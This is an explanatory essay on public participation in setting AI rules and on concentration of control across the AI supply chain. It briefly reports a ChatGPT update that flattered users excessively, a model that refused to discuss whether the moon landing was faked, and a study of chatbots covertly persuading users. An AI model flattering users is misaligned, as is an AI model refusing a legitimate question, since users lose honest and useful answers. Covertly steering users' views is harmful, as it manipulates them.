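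AI persuasion is much weaker when the subject has to come up naturally. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever this fit naturally into the conversation. This shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point of support for a specific proposal. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation shifted opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

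The results differed mainly because the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen the chatbot mention basic income. The researchers then added economics news and suggested topics to the app, but 40% still never saw the subject mentioned. If the chatbot had no effect on those people, it shifted the others by about 0.06 standard deviations on average, still far less than the open conversation did. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, before it could fade.

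Their results are reassuring about everyday chatbot use but less so about public consultations, where people have agreed to discuss a particular subject. In a side experiment, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that was secretly either favourable to it or balanced. The favourable one shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 of that shift remained three weeks later. If an AI company used its own chatbot to ask the public about AI, a slight bias in the chatbot could affect the answers. Organisers could reduce that risk by recording people's views before the AI says anything, much as doctors can commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

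### Writing a constitution for Claude

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tested whether the public could write the rules for a language model. Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region (*Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). They left out people who had never heard of generative AI, because an earlier trial that included them had produced poor data.

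Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. Most had to vote on 30 statements before adding one. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, offensive statements and ones they considered irrelevant, which left 275. They rejected a statement that AI should report illegal activity because the model had no way to report anything, although AI agents can now send emails.

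Software then sorted participants into two groups according to how they had voted. The researchers gave each statement a score for "group-aware consensus", which multiplies the share of each group that agreed:

score = share of group A that agreed × share of group B that agreed.

Suppose group A has 650 people, group B has 350, and 98% of A but only 50% of B agree with a statement. About 81% of all participants agree with it, but it scores only 0.49. A statement that 86% of each group agrees with scores 0.74. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had as many ideas as Anthropic's existing constitution, the list of principles the company used to train its Claude models. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so only the second statement would have qualified.

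Finally, they reworded the statements as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." They trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. During this kind of training, a model uses the principles to choose the better of two answers.

About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on people with disabilities. The two models scored about the same on maths and language tests, and raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including disability. It also explained the evidence when asked whether the moon landing was faked, while the other model refused to answer.

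These differences suggest that the public's rules had some effect, but Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers still had to test how well models follow particular principles.

The public's model was an experiment rather than a product, but Anthropic used one of the results when it released Claude 3 in March 2024, adding a principle about being accessible to people with disabilities. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its constitution with a much longer document that its staff wrote with advice from outside experts.

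Anthropic has since consulted many more people, but with more general questions. It used an AI interviewer to ask 80,508 people in 159 countries what they wanted from AI and what they feared. Anthropic (2026) also surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans and found that 64% feared job losses and 56% feared becoming mentally dependent on AI. Results like these may influence the company's priorities, but their effect on a model is harder to trace than the effect of a vote on a specific rule.

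### OpenAI's grants and its Model Spec

In 2023, OpenAI instead gave ten outside teams $100,000 each to design democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. In one of these projects, Andrew Konya and colleagues had Americans develop guidelines for how chatbots should answer questions about medical advice, vaccines and wars. Each set of guidelines won the support of at least three quarters of participants. OpenAI was not obliged to use any of the methods or proposals that the grants produced.

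In early 2024 OpenAI set up its own team to continue the work, and in 2025 it consulted the public about its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries took part. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of between 5 and 20 chatbot requests and explained their choices, without reading the Spec.

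An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. This agreement doesn't show that people approved of the Spec, because the AI had to interpret vague rules, and its earlier training on human preferences may have made it agree with people more.

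Researchers and AI systems turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the guidelines on political content were among those that changed. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

The reviewers had a reasonable case for not accepting everything. Participants judged one answer at a time, so someone might have approved of a persuasive political message without considering what would happen if a campaign sent out millions of them. But participants could have considered that if OpenAI had asked them. OpenAI has since said it is investing in public feedback mechanisms to help keep people in control of how AI behaves.

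### Projects outside the product teams

Other projects collect opinions that any developer can use. For the PRISM dataset, published in 2024, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries. Each person filled in a survey about themselves and had up to six conversations with AI models, some about values or controversial subjects. Participants saw answers from up to four models at a time and scored them from 1 to 100. The team showed that the choice of participants could change which models ranked highest. Researchers have used PRISM to study how models could adapt to people who disagree, but the project didn't change a model.

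The Collective Intelligence Project also runs Global Dialogues, a series of consultations begun in 2024. In each round, about 1,000 people from dozens of countries answer questions about AI in their own words and vote on each other's answers. The project publishes the results and has used public input to design tests of AI models. Developers whose models do badly on these tests may want to improve them, but don't have to.

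The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers described in *Science* in 2024, helps people find common ground. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. An AI drafts several statements meant to represent the whole group, predicts how each member would rank them, and shows the group the likely winner. Members criticise that statement, the AI writes revised versions, and the members choose between them.

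More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. That may be because people came to understand each other better, or because a well-written statement persuaded them. The method could be used to steer AI, but these experiments did not do so because the questions were about British public policy.

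*Habermolt* (2026) describes a platform where AI agents take part in discussions on people's behalf. Opinions that the agents wrote on their own were more alike (average similarity 0.75) than opinions based on interviewing each person about the subject (0.65). Giving agents longer profiles of their users did not make the opinions more distinctive. When people delegate their part in a discussion to agents, the discussion may therefore lose some of the diversity that made it worth consulting them.

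### When participants can make rules stick

Citizens' assemblies give ordinary people more time to think than an online survey does. In early 2024, during its presidency of the EU Council, Belgium brought together 60 randomly chosen residents for three weekends to discuss AI. They heard from experts, debated and wrote recommendations that no government had to follow. An assembly can have more influence if its proposals go to a public vote. Ireland held a referendum on abortion in 2018 after a citizens' assembly recommended changing the law, and voters approved the change.

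Legislation is binding, though most people influence it only through the representatives they elect. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned some uses of AI, including most systems that infer employees' emotions at work. A company can lobby against a rule or challenge it in court, but it can't simply decline it as it could a suggestion from a consultation. Lawmakers can also revise the law, as they did when they postponed the Act's human oversight duties.

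Workers can influence AI through their employers. About 11,500 film and television writers went on strike in Hollywood in 2023, partly over AI. After 148 days they won an agreement under which studios can't treat AI as a writer or make writers use it. Writers may use AI if the studio consents, and studios must tell writers if any material they give them came from AI. The agreement also set minimum numbers of writers for many series, which helps preserve jobs where junior writers can learn.

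Other unions have won different kinds of protection:

- Hollywood actors secured a right in 2023 to consent to digital copies of themselves and be paid for them. Video game performers won similar protections in 2025.
- Hospitality workers in Las Vegas negotiated advance notice of new technology in 2023, and severance pay for people who lose their jobs to it.
- Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts approved a six-year contract in 2025 that bars fully automated equipment but allows some semi-automated machinery.

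In Germany, elected works councils have a legal right to negotiate over technology that could monitor employees. But in 2024 a Hamburg court rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts. The right did not apply because the company could not see what staff did in those accounts.

Collective bargaining gives workers power over which tasks employers automate, but only where workers are organised. In the US, about 6% of private-sector employees belong to a union. Unions also represent people who already have jobs, whose interests may differ from those of customers or newcomers.

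| Process | What people contribute | Who has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Statements and votes | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's collective alignment | Rankings and reasons | OpenAI's internal reviewers |
| PRISM | Ratings of AI answers | Developers who use the data |
| Global Dialogues | Answers and votes | Developers or governments that use the results |
| Habermas Machine | Opinions, criticisms and rankings | The group chooses a statement, and the organiser decides what to do with it |
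| Belgian citizens' panel | Recommendations | Governments |
| EU AI Act | Votes for representatives | Lawmakers, within limits set by the courts |
| Hollywood writers' agreement | A strike and a vote on the contract | Studios and writers jointly |

### Do the public know enough?

Critics of participation argue that most people don't understand AI well enough to steer it. The public's expectations of AI do differ from those of the people who build it. In August 2026, Anthropic asked its staff and a large sample of US adults many of the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

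The gap partly reflects how well people know the technology. Among US adults who used AI at work, 26% said it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic staff. But in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues therefore found that the groups disagreed about what AI would be able to do but had similar ideas about what that would mean for jobs.

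The comparison isn't perfect. The Korean summary *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026) explains that the US adults came from an opt-in online panel and, unlike staff, could answer "don't know". Between 12% and 21% did so, depending on the question, and the researchers excluded those answers. Staff may also be too optimistic about their own product, or may know about progress the public hasn't seen yet.

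AI experts are also more positive than the public about AI's effects. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that 73% of experts were positive about its effect on jobs, compared with 23% of the US public. For medical care, the figures were 84% and 44%. People who expect to keep their jobs may find it easier to be positive about AI.

Gaps like these are a reason to inform participants rather than exclude them. An AI engineer knows more about what a model will be able to do next year, but a nurse knows more about what happens on a ward when a machine raises too many false alarms. A consultation could show people both sets of forecasts and ask which rules they would want if each proved right. Their answers would then depend less on how well they can predict AI progress.

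### Whose views count, and how to combine them

A sample of 1,000 people is large enough for a national survey if it is chosen well, but most of these projects left out particular kinds of people. The constitution experiment included only Americans who had heard of generative AI, and OpenAI's participants had to read English. Anthropic's 80,508 interviewees all used Claude, so interviewing more users would not have shown what non-users think. Random selection, translation and paying people for their time can help, but some people will still refuse to take part.

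Majorities can also overrule minorities. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticizes Collective Constitutional AI as a kind of majority rule. The group-aware score partly addresses this, because a statement needs support from both groups, but it protects only groups that the software identifies from people's votes. Suppose disabled people make up 5% of each group and all of them oppose a statement that everyone else supports. The statement still scores 0.90 (0.95 × 0.95) and easily gets in. Protecting a minority like this requires a right that votes cannot override, or a separate say for the people most affected.

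Even a perfect sample may not have a single collective preference. Suppose three people rank three ways a chatbot could respond to a risky question:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Refuse | Answer with a warning | Answer plainly |
| Ben | Answer with a warning | Answer plainly | Refuse |
| Chen | Answer plainly | Refuse | Answer with a warning |

Two of the three prefer a refusal to a warning, two prefer a warning to a plain answer, and two prefer a plain answer to a refusal. Whichever response the developer chooses, a majority would prefer another.

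The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no way of combining rankings can fully solve this problem. With three or more options, no method can accept every possible set of rankings, always produce a consistent order, and meet three further conditions: if everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too; the group's choice between two options must depend only on how people rank those two; and no single person may decide every result.

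Participation can still be useful despite Arrow's theorem. The cycle in the table would disappear if the options lay on a line from cautious to permissive and each person liked options less the further they were from that person's favourite. Chen's preferences don't fit this pattern because he ranks the middle option last. Scores like those in PRISM contain more information than rankings, so they avoid the theorem, but one person's 70 may mean the same as another's 90. Discussion can also change what people want or produce an option they all prefer.

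Voting on principles one at a time avoids the cycle, but people may endorse principles that conflict. They may want a chatbot to be both honest and kind, for example, without saying which matters more when it has to give someone bad news. Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve such conflicts. Asking participants about specific cases, as OpenAI did, reveals more about how they would resolve them, though somebody still has to turn the answers into a rule.

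### Consultation without power

Mona Sloane and colleagues argued in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) that companies can use consultation to make a system look fairer without giving anyone more control over it, which they called "participation-washing". They pointed out that many people already contribute to AI without recognition, for example by labelling data for low pay. In *Power to the People?* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues warned that participation can serve the interests of the organisation running it, and that involving people doesn't by itself remove inequalities of power.

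Collective Constitutional AI and OpenAI's consultation are open to this criticism, since the companies chose the questions, the participants and which results to use. But both companies published their data, and both projects led to at least some changes. A company can also learn from a consultation about a problem it would have been willing to fix anyway, such as poor support for people with disabilities.

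Leodex's *Anthropic Survey* reports that in Anthropic's national survey of Americans, only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, while 43% trusted independent experts. More than 70% wanted the government to play a role in regulating AI.

A company could give participants more power without letting them write every rule. It could promise before a consultation to adopt any proposal that passes an agreed threshold, unless an independent panel finds it unsafe or illegal. It could also let participants choose some of the questions, and ask them afterwards whether the new rule matches what they meant. Researchers could then compare the model's behaviour before and after the change. But the company remains free to break such a promise unless a contract or a law enforces it.

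## How concentrated is control over AI, and what does that do to human judgement?

A company risks little by breaking a promise to the public if its users have no alternative. Users' choices depend on how many firms supply AI and on what those firms can do to a model once people rely on it.

### Market share and control

Control over an AI model is the power to set its behaviour, change it, price it or withdraw it. This differs from market share, which is a firm's portion of sales or use. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users excessively, then withdrew it within days. That August it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying customers after many users complained. Users had some influence over these decisions, but only OpenAI could make them.

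A firm can have a large market share but little control over its model, or the reverse. A developer with 2% of the market still has full control over its model, which matters to any customer who can't switch. The developer of a popular open-weight model may have far more users but less control, because those users can keep running the version they already have.

### From chips to chatbots

AI firms also depend on one another. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) covers relationships between about 9,700 organisations, which a language model extracted from more than 13,000 public documents. "Upstream" firms supply chips, computing power or money to "downstream" firms. The map is most complete around the 36 model developers where the search started, and it omits private deals.

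Nvidia designs most of the specialised chips that AI runs on. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. According to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), data-centre sales made up 93% of that revenue, and the gross margin was 74.8%, which means Nvidia kept about $75 of every $100 in sales after the direct cost of its products. Customers with good alternatives would probably not pay that much.

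Nvidia also depends on other companies. "Hyperscalers", the companies with the largest data centres, accounted for $60.1 billion of its quarterly revenue, more than half the total, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia relies on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make its chips, and TSMC needs machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

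The hyperscalers rent out much of their computing power as cloud services. Amazon had 26% of that market in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16% (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*). Few companies can match their spending. Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Google's parent Alphabet up to $205 billion and Microsoft about $170 billion (Fortune, October 2026, *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*).

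Cloud services include ordinary storage and software hosting, so these shares only roughly indicate who controls computing power for AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It estimates that Google alone owns about a quarter, and all Chinese companies together own about 5%. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of the computing power they use.

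The applications people use are at the far end of the chain. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). PPC Land reported in October 2026 that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. The figures aren't directly comparable, since someone who opens an app once a month counts only in a monthly total. Many people also use both, so the totals overlap.

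### Measuring concentration

Competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI). They square each firm's percentage share of the market and add up the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten equal firms score 1,000. US agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. For cloud services, Haranas gives shares of 26%, 19%, 16%, 4%, 4% and 3%, then three firms with 2% each and twelve with about 1%:

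26² + 19² + 16² + 4² + 4² + 3² + (3 × 2²) + (12 × 1²) = 1,358.

Dividing 10,000 by this number gives about 7.4, so the market is as concentrated as one with between seven and eight equally sized firms. It has become slightly less concentrated. The five largest firms' contribution to the index fell from 1,435 to 1,325 in a year, mainly because Amazon lost market share.

In *Artificial Intelligence: Supply-Chain Chokepoints and the Reach of Industrial Policy*, Akimitsu (2026) applied the same index to the rest of the AI supply chain and found that concentration rises sharply upstream. The table combines those results with the cloud figure above.

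| Layer | Largest firm's share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins chips to memory | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| AI chips | 86% (Nvidia) | at least 7,400 |
| High-speed memory | 57% | 4,174 |
| Cloud services | 26% (Amazon) | about 1,360 |
| Use of frontier models | 19% | about 1,150 |

The figure for AI chips is the square of the largest supplier's share, 86%, so including other suppliers could only raise it. That share was probably calculated without most of the chips Google designs for its own use, which Epoch AI estimates provide about a fifth of the world's AI computing power. The figure for models comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Its users are mostly people who like to switch between models, and most ChatGPT users never use it.

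The index also depends on how the market is defined. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used at the end of 2025. If those five were the whole market, the index would be about 2,200. But Epoch AI says they probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power, in which case they would contribute less than 560 to a worldwide index.

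Frontier AI development is far more concentrated by country than by organisation. Akimitsu calculates a concentration index of about 490 for frontier developers when each organisation counts separately. Grouping them by country gives about 5,500 for the first half of 2026, because nearly all of them are American or Chinese.

Some changes in control don't affect the index. secwatch.observer reports that Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the website where many developers publish open-weight models. The two companies sell different things, so the purchase wouldn't change any firm's share of either market, but the main chip supplier would own an important channel for distributing models.

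A high concentration score doesn't prove that a firm is abusing its position, either. Akimitsu cites economists who warn that a market can become concentrated because one firm makes a better product.

### Why AI favours large firms

*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) argues that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. Training a model costs the same however many people use it.

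Suppose, with invented numbers, that training a model costs $2 billion and answering one customer's questions costs $50 a year. A developer with 10 million customers has to earn $250 from each to cover a year's costs. One with 200 million needs only $60, so it can charge less or spend more on its next model.

Serving customers is also expensive, which weakens the effect. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI used about half its computing power for research and training and the other half to run its models. The computing power needed to run the models grows with the number of users, so adding customers doesn't reduce that cost per person much.

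Computing power is also scarce. A developer that wants to train a frontier model needs hundreds of thousands of chips, and chipmakers can't quickly produce more. Firms that order early and pay in advance get chips first. Once a product has many users, the developer can learn from their questions and corrections where the model fails, which helps it improve the model and attract more users. Rivals can partly make up for having fewer users by paying experts to write and grade examples.

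The largest firms gain further strength from owning businesses at several layers of the AI industry. Google designs chips, rents out computing power, trains its own models and can offer them to everyone who uses its search engine. It also supplies and partly owns Anthropic, one of its main rivals in developing models.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used its legal powers to obtain unpublished documents on deals between cloud companies and AI developers. Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) reports that the investors received shares, rights to some revenue and, to varying degrees, a say in decisions. The developers had to spend a large portion of the investment on the investor's cloud services, so much of the money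 could return to the investor as sales.

The deals gave the developers discounted computing power, which helped them challenge larger companies. But the deals also gave the cloud companies confidential information about the developers' models and customers, which they could use to build competing products. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said in the agency's announcement that such partnerships "can create lock-in". The staff report listed lock-in only as a possibility to watch, and did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

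### Signs of competition

No developer has pulled clear of the others. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, in units equal to one Nvidia H100 chip, were:

| Developer | Computing power used | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
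| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

SpaceXAI grew out of xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, so a newcomer with enough money could still join this group. The company now rents some of its computing power to Anthropic and Google. That makes it harder for any one cloud company to cut off a rival, but it also makes competitors depend more on each other.

Prices have also fallen quickly. Stanford HAI's AI Index for 2025 found that the price of using a model that matches GPT-3.5 on a standard test fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens (pieces of words) between November 2022 and October 2024. Customers who always want the newest model save less, but a monopoly would have had little reason to cut prices so far.

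The best open-weight models are Chinese and are some months behind the leading closed models, which is close enough for many tasks. Akimitsu reports that Chinese open-weight models handled about 66% of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026. If a developer of closed models raised prices sharply, it would lose customers to these open-weight models, at least those able to switch. The delay matters more in security research or drug discovery, where a few months' advantage may decide who finds something first.

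All this is good evidence that no single firm controls AI models. It is weaker evidence that users have power over the model they use, because a hospital that has built its records system around one model can't switch as easily as a programmer on OpenRouter.

### Dependence on a supplier

A firm that hands work to AI may lose the staff who could do it without AI, or its staff may forget how, as the accountants Rinta-Kahila studied did. The firm then has less bargaining power when its AI supplier raises the price.

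Suppose an accounting firm could do a job by hand for $2 million a year. While its staff keep the skill, an AI supplier can't charge more than that. Once they lose it, the firm would also have to spend $3 million on retraining. With that expense spread over five years, going back to manual work would cost $2.6 million a year, and the supplier could raise its price to that level.

Competition between suppliers can limit the price much more than a firm's own expertise does. If a competing AI costs $1.1 million a year and switching to it costs $500,000, the first supplier can charge at most $1.2 million a year over the same five years, whether or not the accountants have kept their skill.

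But the firm has to be able to tell whether the competing AI is as good. If its accountants can no longer spot errors in accounts, it must rely on the sellers' claims or pay someone else to compare the two systems. The accountants may also fail to notice when their existing supplier changes the model in a way that makes it worse at unusual cases.

An AI supplier can do more damage to a firm by withdrawing its product than by raising the price. Akimitsu shows that when an input makes up a small share of a product's cost, even a large increase in its price barely affects the total. If AI accounts for 2% of a firm's costs, doubling its price raises those costs by about 2%. But if the supplier withdraws it and nobody can do the work by hand, the firm may have to stop.

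The coding company Windsurf had a mild version of this problem in June 2025, when Anthropic cut off most of its direct access to Claude models after reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Windsurf said it got less than five days' notice. It steered its users towards Google's model, and survived partly because good alternatives existed and its engineers knew how to connect them.

Having two suppliers helps less if both depend on a third. Cen and colleagues warn that a failure at one supplier far up the chain can spread to everyone who depends on that supplier. When part of Amazon's cloud failed in October 2025, otherwise unrelated services, from games to messaging apps, went down at the same time. A hospital with a backup AI should therefore check whether the backup runs in the same data centres as the main system.

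Firms have more reason to keep some people who can do a task without AI when it takes judgement to assess the results. When quality is obvious, relying on an AI supplier is like relying on a power company. Few firms could generate their own electricity, and it would be wasteful for all of them to learn. But they would notice a power cut, and a power company can't alter electricity to favour one answer over another, as an AI supplier could with its model's output.

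### One adviser for everyone

Even an AI that nobody manipulates or withdraws can make people's judgement worse if everyone learns from it. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu and colleagues model an AI that trains on people's beliefs and then feeds a summary back to them. People start with different beliefs and keep averaging them with those of the people they listen to. In each period,

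new belief = (1 − β) × average of colleagues' beliefs + β × AI's last answer,

where β is how much a person relies on the AI. The AI updates too:

new answer = ρ × last answer + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of people's beliefs.

The weights reflect whose beliefs the AI trains on, and a low ρ means the AI updates quickly. Everyone eventually agrees, but the belief they share may be wrong.

In an invented example, two thirds of a country's doctors work in cities and know about a new street drug. The rest work in the countryside and know about a new pesticide. Each doctor's belief about each subject is a number, and the true value is 1. Doctors who know about a subject start at 1, and the others start at 0. A doctor is four times as likely to be in contact with a given colleague from the same kind of area as with one from the other kind.

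The table shows the belief that all doctors eventually share. The single AI trains on all doctors equally, and everyone gives it a weight of 30%. Each specialised AI trains only on the doctors who know its subject. Those doctors give it a weight of 40%, and the others give it 20%. All the AIs have ρ = 0.5.

| | Street drug | Pesticide |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| One AI for both subjects | 0.70 | 0.30 |
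| A specialised AI for each subject | 0.90 | 0.66 |

With a single AI, city doctors have the same influence on both subjects. If their beliefs have a weight of 70%, the doctors' shared belief is 0.70 about the drug, where city doctors are right, and 0.30 about the pesticide, where they know nothing. Training the AI more on rural doctors raises the pesticide number and lowers the drug number by the same amount, so the two always add up to 1, as they do without AI.

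Specialised AIs avoid this trade-off because one can draw on city doctors' views about the drug while the other draws on rural doctors' views about the pesticide. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, this arrangement improves learning on both subjects compared with having no AI. The two results must then add up to more than 1, so replacing the specialised AIs with a single one must worsen at least one result.

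Frequent retraining also amplifies whatever bias people's conversations already had, because the AI learns from people who have just learned from it. Acemoglu and colleagues show that when an AI updates above a certain speed, almost no choice of training weights reliably improves learning across different societies. In their model, giving a minority extra weight helps when the minority and majority have moderate contact with each other, but it can overcorrect when they have a lot and fail when they have very little.

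The result depends on the single AI weighting people the same way on every subject, which a real language model doesn't have to do. It could learn about street drugs from city doctors and about pesticides from rural doctors. Such a model would act like several specialised ones, though a single firm would still control it.

The doctors in the model also get no new evidence after the start, whereas real doctors would see that patients poisoned by the pesticide weren't recovering. And the model treats ignorance as a belief of 0, when a sensible doctor would say "I don't know" and defer to someone who did. Acemoglu and colleagues leave competition between global AIs for later research, so their proof applies to a monopoly more than to today's market. But competition might not restore much variety, because different companies' models often choose the same wrong answer.

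### Bargaining power when work is no longer needed

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) examines people's influence over society as a whole. It argues that economies and governments have served people's interests partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI can do these things, employers and governments will have less reason to listen to people. This could happen without anyone seizing power, as each organisation hands a little more work to AI to keep up with its competitors.

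The Hollywood writers' strike shows the bargaining power that people stand to lose if AI can replace their work. Studios accepted limits on AI because they needed scripts. If they had been able to get equally good scripts without writers, they could have let the strike continue indefinitely.

This would affect judgement as well as pay. An organisation that needs its nurses has to take some notice when they say a new system is dangerous. If it no longer needs them, they may still be right but have no way to make anyone act on their warning. They would also have fewer chances to use their judgement, which would make it harder to keep.

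Oil-rich countries offer a partial test, since a government funded by oil depends less on taxpayers. Michael Ross found in 2001 that such governments tended to be less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a longer period and reported in 2011 that growing reliance on oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remains one. The evidence suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government needs less money from its citizens, though Norway still needs its citizens' work.

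Pensioners are another counterexample, because most of them don't work, yet politicians court them for their votes. But their influence may also depend on support from people who do work, including relatives and former colleagues, and who expect to retire too. No democracy has yet had to protect its citizens' influence when almost none of their work was needed.

The argument also assumes that AI keeps improving until it can replace most people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and notes that they take uninterrupted technological progress for granted. It is reasonable to plan for this outcome given how rapidly AI has progressed so far, but slow adoption, physical work that robots can't do and public resistance could each give people time to respond.

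Breaking up large AI companies would not solve the problem that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because competition is one of its causes. A firm that keeps its human workers when its rivals don't may go out of business. Concentration makes a different outcome more likely, in which the owners of a few firms keep their influence while everyone else loses theirs.

### What competition law and portability can do

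Competition authorities can block mergers and stop dominant firms from treating rivals unfairly. If Microsoft and Google combined their cloud businesses, for example, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration would rise by 2 × 19 × 16 = 608 points to nearly 2,000. Under their guidelines, US regulators would presume the merger was harmful. Vipra and Korinek want authorities to focus on stopping a monopoly in models from spreading to the products built on them.

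The most concentrated layers of the AI supply chain are harder to break up. Akimitsu points out that no US authority can break up ASML or TSMC, and that governments fight over these layers with export controls and subsidies instead. Splitting a large developer could also waste money if each part had to train its own model. Rules against collusion may discourage rivals from agreeing on safety precautions, since an agreement to slow down can look like an agreement to limit supply.

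Portability, the ability to take your data and settings to another supplier, addresses dependence more directly. The EU's Data Act has required cloud companies to make switching easier since September 2025, and it bans switching charges from January 2027. Similar rules for AI could cover a firm's stored instructions, its past conversations and the examples it used to adapt a model.

This would have reduced the $500,000 moving cost in the accounting example, but it wouldn't help staff decide which AI was better. Large data transfers also create new chances for leaks, and shared technical standards may delay features that don't fit them.

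### Open weights and public computing

Open-weight models reduce the developer's control. A hospital that runs one on its own computers can keep the same version for years, test it thoroughly, and continue using it if the developer closes. To do this, it needs staff or a contractor who can understand the model.

The drawback of publishing a model's weights is that nobody can withdraw them later. If researchers discover that the model helps people make weapons, or if someone removes its safeguards, copies will remain in use. Customers also still need chips to run the model, so open weights spread control over models without changing who controls computing power. A developer that has published one model can also keep the next one closed.

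Governments can buy computing power for researchers who don't work for AI companies. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million by the end of that year, over 300 times as many. A public machine of this size can help academics test models and train small ones, but it can't support a competitor to the leading developers.

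Most of the money for a much larger public system would still go to the same chipmakers. At Nvidia's current margin, about three quarters of what a government paid the company would be gross profit. A larger system would also give the government more control over AI, which is reassuring only if citizens can control the government.

### Inspection and outside testing

Regulators can limit how a firm uses its control over AI without changing its market share. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate the models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month.

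These powers could force a developer to correct a model that misleads its users. They don't require the developer to offer a good alternative, and it might delay releasing new models in Europe to avoid the risk of enforcement. Complying with regulation also has fixed costs. A $10 million bill is trivial for a company with $50 billion in revenue but would take half the revenue of a company with $20 million.

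In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed similar duties for US frontier developers. They would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

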